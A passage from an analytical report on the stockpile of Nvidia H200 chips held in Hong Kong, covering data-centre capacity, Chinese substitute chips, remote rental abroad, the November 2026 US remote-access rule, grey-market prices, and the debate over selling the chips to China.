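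The power company is working on the connections. CLP Holdings' *2025 Annual Report* records three new high-voltage substations for data centres in 2025 alone.

### New data centres will come late

CBRE counts 653 megawatts of data-centre capacity under construction or announced in Hong Kong. If developers built all of it and filled it with only H200s, it could run about 522,000 of them, or 87 per cent of the stockpile.

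Developers are unlikely to build enough data-centre space for the chips in time. w.media's *Hong Kong poised for AI-driven growth surge* reports that, according to the property company JLL, they completed enough space for just over 150 megawatts in the four years from 2022 to 2025. At that rate the city would need about 20 years to add the 750 megawatts the chips require. Construction should speed up, as JLL sees potential for another 4.8 million square feet between 2026 and 2029, compared with 1.8 million in the earlier period. At the same power per square foot, that would provide 400 megawatts, enough for 320,000 H200s, although new buildings may well supply more power per square foot.

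Some of the new space will suit AI. Equinix has opened a data centre in the city with liquid cooling, which removes heat from densely packed chips better than air does, according to Telecompaper's *Equinix opens AI-ready data centre in Hong Kong*. China Mobile has opened one in Fo Tan, in the New Territories, that can hold up to 10,000 racks. If each rack could hold one eight-chip H200 server, the building would take 80,000 chips, or 13 per cent of the stockpile. CBRE says the site supports AI work but doesn't say how much power each rack has or how many racks are free.

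The largest project is Sandy Ridge, near the border with Shenzhen, with about 250,000 square metres of floor space. In *Asia Pacific Data Centre Investment Hits Record High* (2026), CBRE expects it to begin operating from 2029, when the H200 will be more than five years old. China Money Network reports that the government's 2025 auction of the site attracted only one bid, from the mainland company Range Intelligent. In September 2026 Range was seeking about $2.6 billion in loans, and bankers had doubts about its plans for the site and its ability to repay.

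Xu recommends that Hong Kong stop trying to house all its computing within the city and use data centres in nearby mainland cities such as Huizhou and Jiangmen, where power is more plentiful. That would be sensible for most of the city's computing, but the H200s would have to cross the customs border, which requires the import approval that Beijing has withheld.

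## What Chinese companies use while the chips wait

Hong Kong has room to run perhaps 5 to 14 per cent of the stockpile, so Chinese companies must find most of their computing power elsewhere. They can buy Chinese processors, order weaker Nvidia cards that US rules allow, rent Nvidia chips in other countries, or pay far above the normal price on the unofficial market. Alibaba designs its own chips, has reportedly ordered the weaker Nvidia cards and reportedly uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which suggests no single substitute is good enough.

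### Chinese processors compared with the H200

Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing-based chip designer, were on course to dominate China's AI server market, as Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). Huawei sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. The Ascend 910C has been on the market since 2025, and Huawei announced specifications for later generations in September of that year.

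| Chip | Availability | Arithmetic rate (teraFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | since 2024 | 990 at 16 bits, 1,979 at 8 bits | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | since 2025 | about 780 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | planned for early 2027 | 2,000 at 8 bits | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |

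The rates for the 950DT and 960DT are Huawei's 2025 targets, and finished chips often differ from targets. The 950DT nearly matches the H200 on memory but calculates half as fast.

Judging by its announced specifications, Huawei's Ascend 960DT would close the gap with the H200. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with twice the H200's memory and bandwidth. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought the release forward by three quarters, but warns that some of the announced numbers are not yet backed by a data sheet.

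Cambricon has disclosed much less. Press accounts usually credit its Siyuan 590 with about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. That would be roughly 250 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, about a quarter of the H200's speed. Alibaba's own processor has 96 gigabytes of memory, about two-thirds of the H200's, and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 700 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's NVLink. Alibaba did not say how fast the chip calculates when it announced it.

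The Chinese chips are not cheap either. Two people told Reuters in September that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, or $37,255, an increase of 20 to 50 per cent in two months. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays the story, adds that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20 to 30 per cent. Measured against the H200's reported order price of about $27,000, a 950DT costs 2.7 times as much for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic:

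950DT: $37,255 ÷ 1,000 teraFLOPS ≈ $37 per teraFLOPS

H200: $27,000 ÷ 1,979 teraFLOPS ≈ $14 per teraFLOPS

### Why they do better at inference

The 950DT is a much better substitute if the job depends on memory. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits and a single user, the H200 needs about 29 milliseconds per token and the 950DT would need 35:

140 gigabytes ÷ 4.0 terabytes per second = 35 milliseconds

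Huawei's chip would produce tokens at 83 per cent of the H200's speed, although its arithmetic rate is only half as high. This comparison slightly overstates the Huawei chip's performance, because operators serve many users at once and arithmetic then matters more. In training, chips process huge batches of text and use each parameter in many calculations, so a chip with half the arithmetic rate takes about twice as long.

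Huawei also divides inference between two kinds of chip. When a user sends a long document, the model first reads the whole text at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer token by token, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR, a variant of the 950DT with slower and cheaper memory, for the reading stage. DT stands for decode (the writing stage) and training.

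Software widens the difference between running a finished model and training one. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to make its Ascend chips able to run every AI model. A company can check whether it has adapted a finished model correctly by comparing the model's answers with those from an Nvidia chip. But a fault in training software may show up only after weeks of work, and one failed chip can interrupt a job that uses thousands of chips.

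DeepSeek apparently ran into such problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. But training on Chinese chips is possible. In January 2026 the Chinese AI company Zhipu said it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei hardware. This shows that the software works, but the model was far smaller than the largest language models, so it doesn't show whether the software works at the scale for which companies want H200s.

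### How many chips China can make

Published estimates of 2026 production date from late 2025 and describe planned output. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, the same number as the H200s in the stockpile. The 910C delivers 780 teraFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic and the H200 delivers 990, so a full year of 910C production at that target would provide about 79 per cent of the stockpile's 16-bit computing capacity. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the more capable 590 and 690.

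Both companies depend mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so it has to print each fine layer in several passes with older equipment. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Bloomberg's sources said that only about 20 per cent of Cambricon's best chips came out usable. If that was still the yield, SMIC would have to make 1.5 million chips to deliver 300,000.

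The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that AI processors need beside them. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Reuters' sources blamed soaring memory costs for the price rises in September, and the smaller Chinese chipmakers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts.

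Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie notes. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Even then, customers could still get far fewer chips than they want, because suppliers can have nearly all of a market when their main competitor is shut out.

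The US government is also trying to stop Chinese designers from getting around SMIC's limits. The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders for advanced processors from designers in restricted countries. It leaves fewer ways for a factory to show that such a chip is not a controlled data-centre product.

### Three million workstation cards

The largest reported order for a substitute is for another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Two sources put the price at about $11,400 a card, and two said that Chinese orders totaled more than six million cards.

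Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 for powerful desktop computers. It has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many general-purpose processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Its GDDR7 memory, the type used in gaming cards, is slower than the H200's stacked memory. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second. If the RTX Pro 5500 does the same, it has 37 per cent of the H200's bandwidth.

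A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would need two of these cards. At 8 bits it takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one, leaving 14 gigabytes for users' conversations. Linking many cards is harder, because Nvidia's current workstation cards have no NVLink and exchange data through the standard connector, at about a seventh of NVLink's speed. That rules the card out for most large training jobs but matters little for a model that fits on one or two cards. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites three sources who said the buyers plan to use it mainly for inference. The card also runs CUDA code, so engineers can keep their existing programs.

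Few of the cards will arrive soon. Nvidia has told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, Stan reports. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards out of three million. Another source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and two expected it to give much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its newest data-centre platform. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a lower figure for the first months, with tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, or about 1 per cent of the six million.

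The order total probably exaggerates demand. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to ask for more than they need, and placing a request with a distributor may cost little. But even a heavily padded order suggests that the companies expect the shortage to last into 2027. Last year they showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. Two of the sources said that hope had faded.

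### Does the card escape both governments' limits?

The RTX Pro 5500 appears to be exempt from US export controls. Since 2023, US rules have exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their total processing performance is below 4,800. Reuters describes the RTX Pro 5500 as an export-compliant workstation chip, which fits that exemption. The RTX 5090 exceeds the limit, so Nvidia has presumably slowed the Pro 5500's AI arithmetic.

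A TPP below 4,800 means an 8-bit rate below 600 teraFLOPS, less than a third of the H200's. The 150,000 to 300,000 cards that the three companies might receive could therefore do at most as much arithmetic as 45,000 to 91,000 H200s. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and sells the card, so the cards apparently stay exempt even if a cloud company puts thousands of them in a data centre.

Beijing's position is much less certain. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D. That could also explain the weak interest in the card, and officials could issue the same instruction again. Beijing also reportedly wants to reserve inference work for Chinese processors, and a card bought mainly for inference competes directly with them.

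Officials may tolerate it because Huawei and Cambricon cannot fill the gap, or they may not have had to decide whether to allow it. Chinese companies also ordered H200s in December 2025 before Beijing had agreed to let the chips in.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese engineers can log in remotely to a data centre in Malaysia. A local operator buys and installs the chips, and the Chinese customer pays for time on them and downloads the finished model. The chips don't enter China, so neither Chinese customs nor the NDRC has a shipment to stop.

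For years, US law allowed Chinese companies to remotely rent chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell them, including Blackwell. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For frontier training, a rented Blackwell cluster is better than the H200s held in Hong Kong.

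The size of this market is hard to establish because the contracts are private. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Another company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Press reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If that figure is right, one rental company arranged to buy hardware worth about as much as the entire stockpile at $20,000 a chip.

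The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May covers chips "for" Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to shut down existing operations. This left it unclear whether a chip in Johor was "for" the Malaysian operator that owned it or the Chinese company that rented all of its time.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

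The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, and their subsidiaries. The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule restricts rentals to large customers but does not ban them.

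A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total. For the H200, that works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can provide up to 757 H200s to Chinese customers without a licence, or about 95 eight-chip servers drawing less than one megawatt. For Blackwell B200s the limit is 333 chips. ByteDance's reported delivery of 10,000 H200s is about 13 times the H200 limit, so an operator would need a licence to rent out a cluster of that size.

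Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as one. Sites that are not linked may each stay under the limit. Such sites would be of little use for training a large model, which needs all its chips to exchange data constantly, but a company could run copies of a finished model at several small ones. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference, though it covers both.

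It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, from needing a licence under the new data-centre rule. This exemption matters to ByteDance and Alibaba. The same chips can run recommender systems or language models, so an operator would have to know what its customer was running to tell whether the exemption applied.

The rule legally took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, as the rule's text specifies. The BIS press release is dated 15 November, and the bureau filed the text for public inspection on the 16th. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report from the 16th, described the rule as taking effect immediately.

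The rule's 90-day transition applies to data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. These data centres must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Johnson, however, applies the transition to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions. A Chinese company that rents a large cluster today can probably keep using it over the winter, but it cannot count on having it in the spring.

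BIS now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. It sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will be sent on to someone else. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company expanding in Johor therefore has to apply for a licence that its American competitors can avoid.

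The weak point is that operators may not know who owns their customers. BIS requires data centres to check customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer can rent through a newly formed company in a third country. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. Malaysia responded by preparing an advisory for its data-centre operators, Tan reported on 24 November. China's commerce ministry had already warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

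The rule could make Beijing more or less likely to approve the chips in Hong Kong. Chinese companies that lose rented clusters abroad will want H200s more and have a stronger case to put to the NDRC. But Beijing could take the rule as further proof that Washington can withdraw Nvidia's technology at any time.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Unofficial prices are the clearest sign of how badly some buyers want Nvidia chips. One person told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The same person said sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips (full story on AsiaOne). The table converts these prices at September's rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar and assumes that the Blackwell server also holds eight chips.

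| Offer or sale | Total price (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) | Per chip (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server, asking price, October 2026 | over 6 million | over 750,000 | over 112,000 |
| H200 server, a year earlier | about 2 million | about 250,000 | about 37,000 |
| Blackwell server, asking price, October 2026 | over 20 million | over 2.5 million | over 373,000 |
| Two H200 cards, university purchase, October 2026 | 874,700 | 437,350 | about 65,000 |

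The server prices per chip somewhat overstate the cost of the chips themselves, because they include ordinary processors, storage and networking. Even if those made up a quarter of the server price, each H200 would cost about 560,000 yuan, three times the $27,000 at which Chinese companies had placed authorised orders.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University published a procurement result for two plug-in H200 cards on 21 October. The university is on the US Entity List, so it could not have been an approved customer under the January rule. The result named a supplier but did not confirm delivery or give the cards' origin. The cards could have entered China before the current licensing system existed.

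The university's price per card is 42 per cent below the asking price per chip in a server. Part of the gap is because the plug-in card is slower and comes without a server. The rest is probably because the server price is only a quote. A buyer may bargain it down or walk away, and an intermediary can quote a price for servers it has yet to find. The university's procurement result is better evidence of what the goods are worth because a buyer and a supplier accepted the price, although the sale can still fall through if the supplier cannot obtain the cards.

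A large release of chips would lower both prices. At 750,000 yuan per chip, the stockpile would be worth about $67 billion, but the price is that high only because so few H200s are for sale. If Beijing admitted even 100,000, most buyers now using intermediaries would have a cheaper option.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number held in Hong Kong.

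The Megaspeed investigation could prove much larger. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations by the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Tang reports. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country. The US statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

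## How much AI training the stockpile could support, and the dispute over selling it

If one company could run all 600,000 H200s together, it could complete a training run in roughly seven weeks that used about fifty times as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If the chips are delivered at all, they will go to rival buyers at different sites, so no company will be able to do this. The figure is an upper limit on the training capacity that Washington has agreed to sell and Beijing has kept out.

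### From chips to training days

The calculation starts with the H200's peak rate at 16 bits:

600,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Chips don't sustain their peak rate in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose they achieve 40 per cent of it, which would be a good result for a large cluster:

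5.9 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

The size of the training run is also an assumption. Outside estimates put GPT-4's at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, the largest runs have grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that pace, leading laboratories would have reached 10²⁷ operations by about the end of 2025. For a run of that size:

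10²⁷ ÷ (2.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days

The table varies the assumptions. The smaller chip numbers are the 150,000 that BIS approved for Tencent, the 55,000 to 82,000 that could run in Hong Kong's vacant data-centre space, and the 10,000 that ByteDance reportedly received.

| Chips | Precision | Share of peak rate | Days for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 49 |
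| 600,000 | 16-bit | 25% | 78 |
| 600,000 | 8-bit | 30% | 32 |
| 150,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 195 |
| 55,000–82,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 356–531 |
| 10,000 | 16-bit | 40% | about 2,900 |

The amount of training the chips could support depends on numerical precision, because the H200 calculates twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most developers still trained at 16 bits in 2025 and that 8-bit training was at an early stage. The 8-bit row assumes a lower share of the peak rate because chips that finish their arithmetic sooner spend more of their time waiting.

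The number of chips matters far more. ByteDance would need eight years to complete the run on 10,000 H200s, by which time the model would be long obsolete. But the same 10,000 chips could repeat a GPT-4-sized run in about two months. The small numbers of chips Beijing has approved are therefore enough to train a useful model, though not to match the largest American runs.

### Why the chips would not work as one machine

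In a large training run, groups of chips process different batches of text and calculate how each parameter should change. They then combine their results before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of changes at 16 bits takes up two terabytes. Sending it between two sites over a line that carries one terabit per second would take 16 seconds:

2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 terabit per second = 16 seconds

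If the 49-day run consisted of 100,000 rounds, each round would last about 42 seconds. Exchanging data between sites could then lengthen the run by more than a third, unless the chips kept calculating while the data travelled. Engineers can reduce the delay by installing more lines, which costs money, or by letting each site work alone for longer before combining results, which can make training less effective. McGuire notes that training is easiest when all the chips are in one place.

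Running all the chips at a single site would cause problems too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, explains in its study of Huawei that as clusters grow, chips spend more time communicating and less time calculating. Breakdowns would also be frequent. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 600,000 would lose one about every four minutes.

Ownership is the larger obstacle, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with one another and have no reason to pool their chips for a shared model.

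The stockpile would still be useful if it were split up, because AI companies use most of their computing power for things other than a single giant training run. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 2025 it divided its capacity about equally between serving users and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Experiments and user requests can run on separate clusters of thousands of chips. So 600,000 scattered H200s would be a poor substitute for one enormous cluster, but they would still relieve China's shortage of computing power.

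### How the stockpile compares with Chinese and American totals

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity, by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so the stockpile comes to 600,000 H100-equivalents. The measure ignores the H200's larger memory, its main difference from the H100, so it understates the chip's value for inference.

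For China's total, the most detailed count is Aqib Zakaria's in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published earlier in 2026. Zakaria added up four sources of computing power:

- about 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports
- 452,000 from smuggled chips
- 904,000 from Chinese-made chips
- 1.03 million rented abroad

They come to about 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until they had finished, but both relied heavily on guesswork. Zakaria was confident only that the total was within a factor of ten.

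The table compares the stockpile with ChinaTalk's total and with Epoch AI's estimates for data centres and chip production. The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an analysis of satellite images and company disclosures.

| Comparison | H100-equivalents | Size of the stockpile relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, July 2026 (projected) | 1.1 million | 55% |
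| Prometheus, Meta's largest US site, May 2026 | 760,000 | 79% |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site, January 2026 | 130,000 | 4.6 times |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 | 7.4 times |
| All computing power available to China, early 2026 | 2.8 million | 21% |
| Huawei's expected output, 2026 | 880,000 | 68% |
| Nvidia's expected output, 2026 | 23 million | 2.6% |

The stockpile would raise China's available computing power by about a fifth, or by a third if chips rented abroad are excluded. It is also about as large as the total smuggled into China through 2025, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports of missing chips and the other on the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles.

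The stockpile's total computing power equals less than ten days of Nvidia's output at the 2026 rate, because the company's chips have become so much faster.

The largest American data centres are also outgrowing the stockpile. If the chips had been installed at one site, it would have been the largest AI data centre in Epoch's records until March 2026, when an Amazon complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 690,000 H100-equivalents. By July it would have been about half the size of Colossus 2. Epoch expects a site to reach two million H100-equivalents in October 2027, more than three times the size of the stockpile.

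The Institute for Progress found that developers had used recent generations of chips to train leading models for about four years on average. For the H200, which went on sale in 2024, that period would end in about 2028. Each month the chips spend in storage leaves less time to use them for this training.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security released its January rule, it quoted Kessler as saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, had already argued that engineers who write for Nvidia's platform tend to stay with it, and that the models they release then run best on American hardware. In their view, if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets the customers,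 the money to develop its next chip and the engineers who will improve its software.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* reports that some Republicans in Congress argued the sales would help control China's AI ambitions by making it rely on a good but second-tier chip that it could not make itself. The administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best available, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. China would get enough chips to discourage it from switching to Huawei, while American companies kept the newest hardware.

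*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, adds that the American ban had been helping Beijing by leaving Chinese companies little choice but to buy Chinese chips. Beijing wanted them to do so even if the chips were worse, and ITIF cites Beijing's rejection of the H20 as evidence.

The last argument is money. Nvidia earns revenue that it can spend on research, and the Treasury collects 25 per cent.

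### The case against selling

Opponents of the sales base their case on China's shortage of computing power. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as America's one clear advantage. He modelled sales of three million H200s in 2026 and concluded that China would acquire more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, those sales would give each company 750,000 chips, compared with 600,000 in the entire stockpile.

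The Institute for Progress modelled the effect on the American lead by estimating how much of the computing power produced in 2026 each country would obtain in nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand and chip supply. It assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on a weaker Blackwell chip, but get 70 per cent as much computing power for its money. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies.

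With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between about 1.3 and 6.7. The higher figures apply if American companies make full use of Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

The study also challenged the idea that an older chip is harmless, since a company with enough money can make up for slower chips by buying more. Using cloud rental prices to stand in for purchase prices, it estimated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending about 50 per cent more on H200s.

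Mast emphasised the military danger in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), listing command and control, surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons among the uses of advanced AI. He also argued that a lead in AI tends to grow because AI helps to improve AI. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the same hearing that the ban on military use would be very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce.

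Mast was less hostile to the January rule than his speech suggests. Nextgov reports that he answered Democratic critics at the hearing by pointing to the rule's ban on military users and limits on remote access. Ten months later he published the licence records and questioned the firms named in them.

### What the forecasts missed

The quantitative studies were right about demand. The Carnegie Endowment cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year without export restrictions. Reuters' sources later said that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

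Forecasts of the sales' effects treated US permission as the only obstacle. The Institute for Progress noted that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200 and expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. McGuire's scenario of three million exported chips also made no allowance for a Chinese refusal. By November, perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 chips had reached the large internet companies, less than 2 per cent of the three million.

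Epoch's production estimates show how much difference the stockpile could make. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, measured in H100-equivalents. Moving 600,000 of them to the Chinese side gives:

(23 million − 0.6 million) ÷ (0.88 million + 0.6 million) ≈ 15

Releasing the whole stockpile would cut the ratio from about 26 to about 15. Three million H200s would cut it to about 5, while the 50,000 that may have arrived would leave it near 25. These ratios don't measure the full American lead, because Nvidia sells to many countries, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Huawei has Chinese competitors. But they support the Carnegie Endowment's view that the important question is whether the United States sells a few hundred thousand H200s or several million.

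The January rule already prevents the several-million scenario, at least for Nvidia, because it caps exports at half of US sales. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*. That would allow about one million for China, which is more than the stockpile but only about a third of the number in McGuire's scenario.

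His critics can also point to Huawei's progress. McGuire and the Institute for Progress both expected Huawei to have nothing as good as the H200 until late 2027, and Huawei now promises the Ascend 960DT in early 2027. The earlier date weakens the case for withholding the H200 only if Huawei can make the new chip in large numbers.

### Would the sales slow Huawei?

The H200s probably would not have reduced the number of chips Huawei makes in 2026. Epoch expects the company to produce about 1.5 million, far more than the 600,000 910Cs it reportedly planned a year earlier. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on production. Epoch expects only about 320,000 of the chips to be 950DTs, the current Huawei model closest to the H200 in memory. Because China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, the Institute for Progress expects H200s to add to the country's computing power without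 replacing Chinese chips.

The sales could still hurt Huawei's profits. Huawei reportedly raised the 950DT's price to more than $37,000 while the H200s stayed in Hong Kong. It would struggle to charge that if customers could freely buy an H200, which calculates twice as fast, for $27,000. Lower prices would leave Huawei with less money for research, although the Chinese government could make up the difference.

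The supporters' argument may become stronger. Epoch expects growing Chinese production to make memory less of a constraint by 2028. Huawei would then need more customers to expand, and each sale it lost to Nvidia could reduce its output. But the H200 will be old by then, so the United States would have to offer a better chip to have the same effect.

Supporters also cannot yet show that the sales keep Chinese developers on American technology, because so few chips have arrived. Even after Washington gave permission, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market-research firm TrendForce, forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about 90 per cent of the high-end market. Many Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia's software, but mainly because of chips they bought earlier, rent abroad or obtain unofficially.

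Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. The plan to make China dependent on the chips works badly because the Chinese government can see its purpose and block the imports.

### Who gained from the sales

Nvidia has gained little from its H200 and related sales in China, which came to $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Before the export controls, China supplied 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire.

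The Treasury may have collected more in duty on the stockpile than Nvidia recorded in sales of these products in China, which were at most about $3.5 billion over two quarters. The duty came to about $4 billion if the whole stockpile passed through the United States and the importers declared $27,000 per chip. If they declared $9,000 per chip, it would be $1.35 billion.

Making the H200s may have left American customers with fewer chips. The Institute for Progress warned that the H200 and Blackwell compete for the same memory, factory lines and packaging, whereas CSIS saw separate supply chains. The Institute's argument is convincing for Blackwell, because TSMC makes both chips on its 4-nanometre process and both use the same type of memory. It applies less to Rubin, which TSMC makes on a newer process.

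The stockpile contains about 85 million gigabytes of memory, as much as roughly 300,000 B300s. Nvidia may have made some of the H200s before Trump allowed the sales, so the policy did not necessarily deprive American buyers of that many chips. But the memory is of no use to American or Chinese AI companies while it sits in a warehouse in Hong Kong.

### The military argument

No published evidence shows the Chinese military using H200s that BIS licensed. This is weak reassurance, since few chips have arrived and the rule doesn't set up an inspection programme in China.

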